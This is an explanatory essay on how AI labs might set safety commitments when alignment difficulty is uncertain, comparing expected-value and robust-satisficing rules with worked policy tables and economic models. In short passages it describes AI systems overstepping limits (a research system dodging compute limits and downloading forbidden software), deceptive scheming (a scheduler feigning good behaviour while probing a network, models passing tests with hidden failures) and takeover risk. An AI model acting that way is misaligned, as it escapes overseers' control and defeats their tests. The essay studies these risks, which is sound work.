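# Choosing an AI lab's safety commitments: good enough in every scenario, or best on expected value

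## The choice a lab faces and why it is hard

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, publish safety commitments that state what they will or will not do to limit the risk from those systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a set. A lab may promise to test a new model before release, to guard it against theft, or to stop training when tests turn up something alarming. Such promises are hard to write because their worth depends on how difficult it is to make a very capable AI system do what its developers intend, and a lab has to publish them before anyone knows how difficult that is. If it turns out to be easy, a lab that promised to stop at the first bad sign may lose months of useful work for no benefit. If it turns out to be very hard, a lab that promised only to test and patch may build something it cannot control.

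Alignment is the task of making an AI system do what its developers intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to infer what it has learned from how it acts. That inference gets harder as the system becomes more capable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though the reverse is easy.

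A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system could cause great harm. The difficulty of alignment matters most in threat models where the system itself is the source of the harm, for instance because it sabotages the work its developers give it. It matters less where the system is perfectly obedient and the harm comes from a person who orders it to help make a weapon.

Labs set out their safety commitments in scaling policies, documents that link levels of AI capability to the safeguards those levels require. The policies are built from if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the lab will have a certain safeguard in place before it goes further. In March 2023 Anthropic announced that it planned to make such commitments, and it published its first scaling policy later that year. The if-then form lets a lab put off some safeguards until a dangerous capability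 appears, but someone still has to judge which safeguards are enough, and that depends on how hard alignment is.

### Three scenarios and ten levels

Anthropic's 2023 document divides the possible difficulty of alignment into three scenarios. The company thought it should act very differently in each.

In the optimistic scenario, techniques that already existed in 2023 are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic named reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI system does much of the rating, guided by a written list of principles. A catastrophic safety failure is unlikely in this scenario whatever Anthropic does, and the company thought it might turn to helping policymakers with the wider upheaval from advanced AI. In the intermediate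 scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it, so a lab should focus on identifying the dangers and on finding and spreading safe ways to train AI. In the pessimistic scenario, the safety problem is essentially unsolvable. A lab should then collect evidence that safety techniques fail and warn the world's institutions so they can prevent the development of dangerous systems. For a "near-pessimistic" case, Anthropic also mentioned halting AI progress while safety research continued.

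Anthropic did not assign probabilities to the three scenarios. It warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. It chose a "portfolio approach" to research, with some projects that would help if alignment is easy and others that would help if it is hard. A lab can split its research budget this way, but it must either train the next model or wait, and the two extreme scenarios call for opposite choices.

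Three categories are also rather coarse. In 2023, the researcher Sammy Martin proposed a finer scale with ten levels, each paired with a technique that would be sufficient if alignment were that hard. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) expands the scale.

At level 2, human feedback is enough if developers apply it carefully. Failures at this end of the scale are straightforward. In the article's example, an automated research system tried to get around limits on its computing time and download software it wasn't permitted to use, because its objective rewarded finished research and didn't include resource use. The system was not exploiting gaps in its oversight, and its developers caught it.

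At level 6 the system has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well because good behaviour serves that goal. The article's example is a factory scheduler that produces excellent schedules while quietly studying the factory's network for a weakness. It passes up every small chance to misbehave because it is waiting for one that is certain to work. Behavioural tests will not expose such a system, however good they are, so developers would need interpretability tools, which examine what goes on inside the model.

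At level 8, a system's abilities jump so suddenly that techniques proven on weaker systems stop working, and experiments on the stronger ones are too dangerous to run. Developers would need a sound theory in advance. At level 10, aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle.

How much protection a promise gives depends on the level. Suppose a lab promises to pause when its tests show dangerous behaviour. At level 2, the tests work and the promise protects people. At level 6, the dangerous model passes the tests, so the lab won't pause unless it can also examine the model's internals. At level 8, the lab may pause too late, after it has already built the model the pause was meant to prevent.

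### How far informed people disagree

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a single joint project might build human-level AI safely, reports little scientific consensus on which level is the true one. It suggests that the problem is more likely to be hard if deception and the gaming of rewards prove stubborn, and easier if the methods for reducing them keep working as models grow. People who have followed this evidence still interpret it differently, including two who work at the same company.

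Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, judged current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He remained very worried about later models because he thought the hard part had yet to arrive. People could still read what a model had done and see whether it was bad, so they could find a fault and train it away. They lose that check once models do work that their overseers cannot follow. To describe how hard alignment might be, Hubinger used a scale from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo moon programme, to settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. He thought a problem as hard as Apollo was still very possible.

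At the start of 2024, he had also estimated the probability of three threat models. He gave a 5–10% chance that training on text alone would create a catastrophic problem, a 10–15% chance that later training by reward would bring out a malign character in the model, and a 20–25% chance that rewarding success at long real-world tasks, such as running a company, would produce a system that seeks power. By late 2025 he had cut the first figure to 1–5%. The third threat still worried him most, and the good news about existing models had little bearing on it because labs had done little training of that kind.

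Two months later, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that he had never been more optimistic. He pointed to automated audits, in which one AI system tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Successive Claude models did better and better in these audits over six months of 2025, and one much-discussed fault, harmful scheming by models that act as agents, fell to essentially zero after simple changes to training. Leike accepted that all this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still understand what the models were doing. He hopes humans will only need to build a system that does alignment research as well as they do, and that they have good reason to trust, which could then align a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). Hubinger also thinks this is a very good plan,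 but warns that making the automated researcher trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems first.

Views vary more widely outside Anthropic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming alignment research makes no further progress. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that alignment will take more person-years of effort than the steam engine and probably fewer than Apollo, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is the most pessimistic of the three. It sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, that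 if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of that essay's authors, debated Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, in August 2026. Yudkowsky opened by claiming that current human institutions more or less cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signaled that he strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). But less than two months later, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

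The camps remained divided through the rest of 2026. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had said in December 2025 that safe AI was possible but would not come without regulation, according to Transformer. By the autumn he was saying that alignment might be impossible, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, a week after OpenAI scrapped a planned model release because tests showed the model was deceptive. In November, Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) interviewed Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

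Much of the disagreement is about how much anyone can infer from the good behaviour of today's models about far more capable ones. In late November, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two researchers who forecast AI progress, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They agreed on more than Patel expected, but they still differed on this question.

Surveys reach more people but settle less than one might hope. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 33% of the AI researchers who answered thought the alignment problem was harder or much harder than other problems in the field. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 57% did. The 2023 survey also asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according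 to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given figures high enough to raise the mean to about three times the median.

Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London instead asked what worries AI researchers most, and only 3.4% of some 3,700 answers named existential risk. That is weak evidence about difficulty, since a person can think catastrophe quite possible and still worry more about misuse this year. Experts also differ in what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that only 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, while the safety researchers among them knew less than the others about practical machine learning. An average of such a group's answers therefore combines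 the views of people who know different parts of the subject.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and two answers

A car insurer cannot tell which driver will crash, but it has the records of millions of drivers and knows quite well how many will. This is risk in the strict sense, because the probabilities are known. A lab's position is closer to what decision theorists call deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model of how actions lead to outcomes. Nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences from which to count failures, and experts disagree even on whether passing a test is evidence of safety. Irving does not claim that his 50% is precise. He offers it as a sign that several of the most basic debates remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

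Even under deep uncertainty, evidence can change people's estimates. Hubinger and Dalrymple both lowered theirs after seeing how models turned out. But the remaining spread is wide enough to reverse a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would certainly avert a catastrophe and would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe. The pause is then worthwhile on expected value if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. If his figure and Dalrymple's 5–8% referred to the same event, the pause would be worthwhile on Amodei's figure but not on Dalrymple's, even if the two men agreed about everything else.

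One answer is to assign probabilities to the difficulty scenarios anyway and pick the policy with the highest expected value, which is the average of a policy's outcomes, each weighted by its scenario's probability. The best short argument for this is that a lab that guards as heavily against a far-fetched scenario as against a probable one will give up a great deal of research and useful products for protection it almost certainly does not need. A lab that declines to name probabilities still has to act, and its actions will make sense under some probabilities and not others. If it publishes rough estimates, critics can at least correct them.

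The other answer is to set a standard and look for a policy that meets it however hard alignment proves to be, even if another policy does better on average. Decision theorists call this robust satisficing. The best short argument for it is that it relies less on the least certain number in the calculation, the probability of catastrophe. Serious researchers disagree about whether that probability is nearer 5% or 50%, so a policy that is best at 5% but ruinous at 50% bets everything on the lower estimate. Extinction would also leave no later decisions in which good average results could make up for the loss.

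## Laying out the options, scenarios and outcomes

Whichever answer a lab prefers, it has to start with a table that has a row for each policy it might adopt, a column for each scenario it might be in, and a score in each cell for how things turn out. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the standard formal version. The decision maker chooses an action c from a set C of available actions, and the scenarios are the possible states of the world s in a set S. A function w(c, s) gives the value of the outcome for each action and state. A lab doesn't know the true state, so it can't just pick the action with the highest value in one column and has to compare whole rows.

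We can rule out some policies without estimating probabilities. Policy d dominates policy c if d does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one, that is, if w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) for every s in S and w(d, s) > w(c, s) for some s. Almost all decision theorists agree that nobody should knowingly choose a dominated policy. They agree much less about how to choose among the remaining policies, because the best policy usually differs from one scenario to another.

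### Four policies in three scenarios

A hypothetical lab is choosing among four policies. Under Proceed, it continues with its present safeguards. Under Trigger, it continues but pauses when test results cross a set threshold. Under Strict, it requires a full safety argument before each step up in capability. Under Halt, it stops developing frontier systems, the most capable ones.

The lab considers three scenarios. Easy and Intermediate roughly match Anthropic's optimistic and intermediate cases. In Hard, alignment is possible, but tests don't reveal the failures, as with the factory scheduler. The scores measure outcomes for the world, from 0 to 100, and are invented for illustration.

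| Policy | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Trigger | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Strict | 70 | 65 | 40 |
| Halt | 20 | 30 | 60 |

A score of 100 means that the world gets the benefits of advanced AI safely and without delay. A policy loses points for harm that AI does and for benefits that the world could safely have had but didn't get. Halt therefore scores only 20 in Easy, where AI would have been safe without it. In Hard it scores 60, because the halt gives researchers time to find the hidden failures. Trigger does well in Intermediate, where the tests work, but badly in Hard, where the model passes them despite its hidden failures. Strict is slower in every scenario, but it has an advantage over Trigger in Hard because it requires positive evidence of safety, beyond a clean test result, before the lab can continue.

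The table assumes that rival labs adopt comparable rules; if the others kept racing, a halt by one lab would protect far less.

No policy in this table dominates another. Proceed is best in Easy, Trigger in Intermediate and Halt in Hard, so no policy dominates any of those three. Strict is never the best, but no policy dominates it either, because it beats Proceed in Intermediate and Hard, Trigger in Hard, and Halt in Easy and Intermediate. The lab therefore needs a rule other than dominance to choose among the four.

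The test would remove a badly designed policy, though. Suppose the lab also considers a secretive version of Strict, in which no outsider may check the safety argument. The lab scores this version 70, 60 and 30, because insiders working alone miss more mistakes when alignment is difficult. Strict scores the same in Easy and higher in the other two scenarios, so the lab can drop the secretive version without knowing which scenario is true.

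### Which scenarios to include

The choice of scenarios can rule out policies before the lab applies any decision rule. If the lab leaves out Hard, Trigger dominates Strict and every other policy dominates Halt, so the two most cautious policies are eliminated without anyone having to defend a probability. Dominitz and Manski describe the general form of this error, in which a decision maker who considers too few states rejects actions that deserved consideration.

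Including too many states causes the reverse problem. The lab could add a scenario in which an outside reviewer of the safety argument steals the model. The secretive version of Strict might do best there, and it would then no longer be dominated, however unlikely the theft, because dominance doesn't depend on probability. Dominitz and Manski think that much of intelligence lies in specifying a realistic set of states, though they admit that this only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic".

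A lab that wants a policy to do acceptably in every "major" scenario has to decide which scenarios are major. It might include any that serious experts consider more than a remote possibility, or only those in which its own choice makes a large difference. These tests can give different answers. A fourth scenario, Unsolvable, is close to Anthropic's pessimistic case. Proceed and Trigger score 0 there, Strict scores 2 and Halt scores 10, because even a halt only delays the building of a system that nobody can align. Some experts take this possibility seriously, but the choice of policy changes the outcome by at most 10 points, compared with 60 in Hard and 80 in Easy. The example leaves Unsolvable out for now because including it would lower every policy's worst score to 10 or less, which would disrupt any rule based on worst cases.

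Electricity planners have faced the same difficulty. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) examines how much generating capacity Britain should procure, using a method based on regret. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available in a given scenario. With 19 scenarios, the method gave 47.8 gigawatts. According to the paper, planners must define the scenarios with considerable care because they determine the result. Assigning plausible probabilities to the scenarios instead gave figures close to the original one. An AI lab can't count on the two methods agreeing so closely, since its best policy for Easy is its worst for Hard.

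How finely the lab divides the scenarios also matters. Suppose it splits Hard into two columns, one for systems whose goals formed early in training and one for systems whose goals formed late, and every policy scores the same in both. The split adds no information about which policy is safer, but it changes the winner if the lab gives every column equal weight. Going from three columns to four lowers Trigger's average from 60 to about 49 and Strict's from about 58 to about 54, which puts Strict ahead.

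Mathematicians have tried to rule out this sort of accident by writing axioms that a sensible decision rule should satisfy. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) applies this approach to several rules. *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (TU Delft, 2010) includes an axiom called column duplication, under which adding a copy of a column should not change the recommended choice. Equal weighting violates it. A lab that has real probabilities can avoid the problem by dividing Hard's probability between the two new columns, but if it uses equal weights because it has no probabilities, its weights depend on how it divides the scenarios into columns. For example, hidden failures begin at level 6 of the ten-level scale, so equal weights on the levels would put about half the total weight on hidden failures, compared with a third for equal weights on the three scenarios.

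The columns could also be threat models, which are more useful to the people building the defences, because a lab worried about theft needs different safeguards from one worried about sabotage by its own model. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the related point that insurers and regulators need a clear idea of what can go wrong before they can price or regulate it. But more than one threat model can be right at once, and Evan Hubinger's three could all be real. A proper table would therefore need a column for each combination of threats that are real and threats that are not, which makes eight columns for three threats.

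Difficulty levels avoid this because only one of them can be true. But they leave out misuse, so the 100 for Proceed in Easy is correct only if the present safeguards deal with it. Difficulty levels are probably the better columns for choosing between testing, pausing and halting, because they determine how much a test result is worth. The lab would still need to check separately that its chosen policy covers misuse and theft.

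### Scoring the outcomes

A lab cannot use decision theory to decide whose welfare to count. Dominitz and Manski treat that as a choice made beforehand, which expresses the decision maker's own preferences. This choice can determine which policy the lab picks. A lab that counted only its own revenue would score Halt near zero in all three scenarios, so some other policy would very likely dominate Halt. A lab that counted everyone now alive would have to weigh the deaths of patients waiting for a cure that AI could have found. If it also counted future generations, extinction would matter far more than a few years' delay.

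The running example contains a debatable judgement of this sort. Halt scores 80 points below the best policy in Easy, but Proceed scores only 60 below the best policy in Hard. By these scores, a needless halt is a bigger loss than a catastrophe that a halt might have averted. Part of the reason is that Halt is far from a perfect solution in Hard. Still, anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than a long delay should lower Proceed's score in Hard to well below zero.

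Whether that change affects the decision depends on the rule. Robust satisficing is the simplest in this respect. The lab sets a floor, the lowest outcome it will accept, and checks which cells reach it. Proceed fails a floor of 30 in Hard whether its score there is 0 or −1,000. Dominance requires only a ranking of the policies within each scenario. Maximin, which picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, requires a ranking of outcomes across scenarios. The lab must judge whether halting in Easy is worse than relying on triggers in Hard, but not by how much.

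Expected value requires more of the scores, because a lab has to weigh a gain in one scenario against a loss in another. Ten points in Easy must therefore be worth the same as ten points in Hard. Minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, needs the same common unit, since the lab compares regrets from different scenarios. Under either rule, lowering Proceed's score in Hard from 0 to −1,000 makes Proceed look much worse. The change doesn't affect Proceed's rank under maximin, because Proceed already had the lowest score in the table.

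Expected value and minimax regret are less demanding in one respect, because they don't depend on where zero lies in each column. Suppose the lab adds 40 points to every score in Easy and 30 to every score in Intermediate. Halt then scores 60 in every scenario, which may seem more natural, since a halt always leaves the world without advanced AI. The gaps between policies within each column stay the same, so expected value and minimax regret select the same policies as before, but maximin and a fixed floor may select different ones. TU Delft calls this property bonus invariance and lists maximin, which it calls the Wald criterion, among the rules that lack it. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) describes the related objection that maximin concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. A lab that uses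 maximin therefore has to defend the level of its scores as well as the gaps between them.

### Filling in the table by simulation

In fields with better models, analysts calculate the scores. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built a 100-by-100 table for climate policy. They created 100 climate-economy models by combining competing versions, from published studies, of four components: population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tested each of the resulting 100 policies in every model. Within each cell, they averaged over the uncertainties they could assign probabilities to, but they kept the 100 models separate because nobody agrees on how probable each one is.

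The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years before the policy chosen by giving every model equal weight. The policy with the lowest average regret also reached zero in 2050. With equal weights, ranking policies by average regret is the same as ranking them by average outcome, because every policy's regret under a given model is measured against the same best outcome. So at least part of the gap must come from something other than aversion to regret. One candidate is the list of options, since the equal-weights policy was not among the 100 that the team compared on regret. A lab should choose the options it compares as carefully as the scenarios.

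Simulation can also help find the scenarios. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a method that uses computation to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts model a proposed policy thousands or even millions of times under different assumptions, then search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails. Those conditions become the scenarios worth discussing. Lempert gives the example of a transport plan for the Sacramento region, where algorithms identified the plan's vulnerabilities. This partly answers the worry about leaving out an important scenario, although the search can only find failures that the model can produce.

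AI policy has made little use of simulation so far. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls it one of the most underused tools in the field. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, reports finding no work that generates thousands of AI scenarios by computer and tests policies against them. It also warns that if several think tanks adapt one shared model, they may all make the same mistake.

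The closest thing to a published table is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026). Gan models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous. The biggest unknown is how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so Gan compares six rules for slowing development under ten assumptions about it. The figures below, for three of those assumptions, show how many percentage points each rule subtracts from the probability of catastrophe, which is 75% at full speed. A minus sign means that the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

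| Rule | Base version | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research scales with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause, with freed computing spent on safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Pause, with all computing spent on customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
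| Capability research done with older models | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |
| Extra safety research at customers' expense | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |

The cap's row is surprising because the cap slows the lab late, when its models are already dangerous. If safety research achieves little, the extra months mostly prolong exposure to them.

On risk alone, the rule of minimum shares dominates three others across all ten versions: the pause that serves only customers, the use of older models, and the extra safety research. But the extra safety research doesn't delay advances in capability, whereas Gan tuned each of the other rules to delay them by a year. Customers would like the pause that sends them all the computing. Gan measures customers' losses for another family of policies, in which the lab does safety research first and resumes development later. Under one of these policies, an 8% risk of catastrophe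 remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. Gan declines to combine risk and services into a single score, so a lab that wanted to apply expected value to these results would have to decide for itself how much service to give up for a given reduction in risk.

The inputs are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates. The results can be quite sensitive to them. If safety research is half as productive as in the base version and the analyst keeps the risk at full speed fixed at 75%, the cap on monthly risk makes catastrophe 6.6 percentage points more likely. If the analyst instead keeps the danger of the unprotected models fixed, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5%, and the cap makes catastrophe 5.4 points less likely. In a companion model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a two-year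 pause that all sides observe leaves a 6.7% chance of catastrophe if the final climb to expert-beating AI would take 18 months at full speed, and a 26.1% chance if it would take 36 months.

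## Choosing the policy with the highest expected value

A lab that is willing to put a probability on each scenario can reduce each row of its table to a single number. If p(s) is the probability of scenario s, the expected value of policy c is

EV(c) = Σ p(s) × w(c, s),

where the sum runs over all the scenarios. Suppose the hypothetical lab gives Easy 50%, Intermediate 35% and Hard 15%. Trigger's expected value is 0.50 × 90 + 0.35 × 75 + 0.15 × 15 = 73.5. Proceed gets 64, Strict 63.75 and Halt 29.5, so the lab should choose Trigger.

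Trigger's lead looks comfortable, but other beliefs give other winners. Each of the four policies comes out on top for somebody:

| Probability of Easy / Intermediate / Hard | Proceed | Trigger | Strict | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 8 / 2 | **93.2** | 87.3 | 69.0 | 21.6 |
| 50 / 35 / 15 | 64.0 | **73.5** | 63.75 | 29.5 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 32.0 | 48.0 | **53.5** | 43.0 |
| 2 / 8 / 90 | 5.2 | 21.3 | 42.6 | **56.8** |

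### Switching points

The policy with the highest expected value depends heavily on how likely the lab thinks each scenario is. If Easy and Intermediate stay in the ratio 10:7, as in the lab's own estimate, Trigger is best until the probability of Hard passes about 39%. Strict is then best until about 69%, and Halt is best above that. Proceed is never best at this ratio, and at any ratio it can be best only if Easy is more than 60% likely.

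Trigger beats Strict by an average of 15.9 points if the truth is Easy or Intermediate, but loses by 25 points if the truth is Hard. The switching point, where the two policies have equal expected value, is therefore a 15.9 / (15.9 + 25) = 39% probability of Hard.

Knowing the switching point is often more useful to a lab than knowing only which policy wins. Two advisers who put the probability of Hard at 5% and 35% disagree widely about alignment, but both should choose Trigger, so they don't need to settle the disagreement. If they put it at 30% and 50%, they do, because their estimates fall on opposite sides of the switching point and favor different policies. Small mistakes near the switching point also lose little expected value. A lab that sticks with Trigger when the probability of Hard is really 45% gives up only 2.5 points, compared with 8.6 at 60%.

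Any errors in the scores carry over to the switching points. For example, someone who thinks a catastrophe is much worse than the table implies might subtract 100 points from the scores of both Proceed and Trigger in Hard. The switch from Trigger to Strict then comes when the probability of Hard is about 11% instead of 39%, so the lab that gives Hard a 15% probability should choose Strict.

### Spreading research is different from choosing a policy

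A lab that is unsure how hard alignment is can hedge by spreading its research across the possibilities, as Anthropic does with its portfolio approach. Some people in the field propose dividing alignment research in proportion to the probability of each level of difficulty. With the probabilities above, 50% of the effort would go to methods that work if alignment is easy, 35% to methods for the intermediate case and 15% to methods for the hard case.

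This split has the highest expected value if each doubling of the effort on a scenario adds the same benefit there. An extra hour on a scenario with probability p and share x then brings an expected benefit proportional to p/x. The best plan makes that benefit equal across scenarios, so the shares must match the probabilities. If benefits instead grow with the square root of effort, the best shares are about 63%, 31% and 6%. And if existing methods already suffice in Easy, more work on them achieves little, so effort should move towards the harder scenarios.

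A lab can't divide its safety policy in this way. The nearest equivalent would be a lottery that picks each scenario's best policy with that scenario's probability, giving Proceed a 50% chance, Trigger 35% and Halt 15%. The lottery's expected value is about 62, more than 11 points below that of choosing Trigger.

### Why maximise expected value at all?

People often defend choosing by expected value on the grounds that results average out over many decisions. A casino can ignore one night's losses because it will play thousands more nights. That defence is weak when one of the possible losses is extinction. The better arguments are based on consistency, and they apply even to one-off decisions.

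The most famous argument for maximising expected value comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage started with preferences between actions and assumed no probabilities. One of his axioms requires that a person can rank any two actions and that their rankings never form a cycle. Another, the sure-thing principle, says that if two actions have the same outcome in some scenario, that outcome should not affect which action the person prefers. Savage proved that anyone who obeys these and several more technical axioms chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility, where utility is a numerical scale for how good outcomes are.

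The utility scale can include a strong aversion to disaster, so a person who maximises expected utility can still be cautious. But the axiom that requires a complete ranking of the options is hard to accept under deep uncertainty. A lab's board might be unable to say whether Trigger is better than Strict, in which case Savage's proof doesn't apply to it.

Sure-loss arguments, which go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, show that acting on inconsistent probabilities can lose money in every scenario. Suppose a lab's security team thinks Hard is 40% likely and pays $30 million for a safeguard that would save $100 million in that scenario. The product team thinks Hard is 5% likely and drops an equivalent safeguard to save $10 million. Each team has acted sensibly by its own estimate, but the lab has the same protection as before and is $20 million poorer in every scenario. Agreeing on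 a single probability would have prevented this loss, but the departments could all agree on 0.1% and still be wildly wrong.

The statistician Abraham Wald connected expected value with dominance in the 1940s. The simplest form of his complete class theorem applies to a finite table in which the decision maker may also choose between policies by lottery. In that case, any policy that no other policy or lottery dominates has the highest expected value for at least one set of probabilities. If Strict were weaker and scored 60, 55 and 30, none of the other three policies would dominate it, but a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Trigger and a one-third chance of Halt would, because it averages about 67, 60 and 30. No set of probabilities would then make Strict the best choice, so the lab could drop it.

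This supports the common claim that every reasonable choice implies probabilities anyway. A lab that picks Trigger over Strict is acting as if Hard were less than 39% likely, given the 10:7 ratio, and its critics can fairly ask whether it believes that. But the theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to use, and all four policies in the example pass its test. Wald also developed maximin, so he evidently didn't think the theorem settled how to choose.

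### What economists' models recommend

Several economists and philosophers have used expected value to ask how fast AI should advance. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumed that advanced AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. A planner chooses how many years T to run it. Leaving out a constant, the expected value is

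EV(T) = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where the first factor is the chance that humanity survives and u is the utility of the consumption that people end up with. The planner should continue while δ × v is less than g. Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today.

If the risk is 1% a year, the planner should continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, that takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. If the benefits of extra consumption fade faster, so that utility approaches a ceiling, the planner should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. At 2% a year, the planner should stop at once in both cases. Jones calls the two risk figures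 "completely made up", yet with logarithmic utility the choice between them determines whether the planner continues for 40 years or stops immediately. The switching point is g/v, or about 1.7% a year.

Jones's other model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at adoption. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility is almost logarithmic when γ is 1.01, and has a ceiling low enough to matter when γ is 2 or 3.

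| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If utility has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the planner is trading lives for lives. With γ = 2 and no medical gains, the planner should refuse risks above a cutoff of 4.9%, almost the same as the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey. In that case, half the field's estimates would be close to or above the cutoff.

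Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption and γ = 2, the cutoff fell from 7.1% to 3.1% without medical gains. With medical gains, it rose from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for economic growth without AI, which reduces the gain from taking the risk, and for pauses that improve safety. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error. The program had been selecting pauses that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause was optimal in certain cases.

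*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion. If nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, the planner in its model may prefer never to build AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. The paper finds that this result changes only if utility has no upper bound, though Jones's results for longer lives suggest that medical gains might also change it.

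In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases the case for speed mainly on those medical gains. He considers only people now alive and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If a successful launch kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching immediately then gives them more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

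Besides comparing an immediate launch with never launching, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Very slow progress can favour an immediate launch, because people die while they wait for little extra safety, but this result depends on the discount rate. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once if future years count fully, but to wait 29 years if the planner discounts them at 3% a year.

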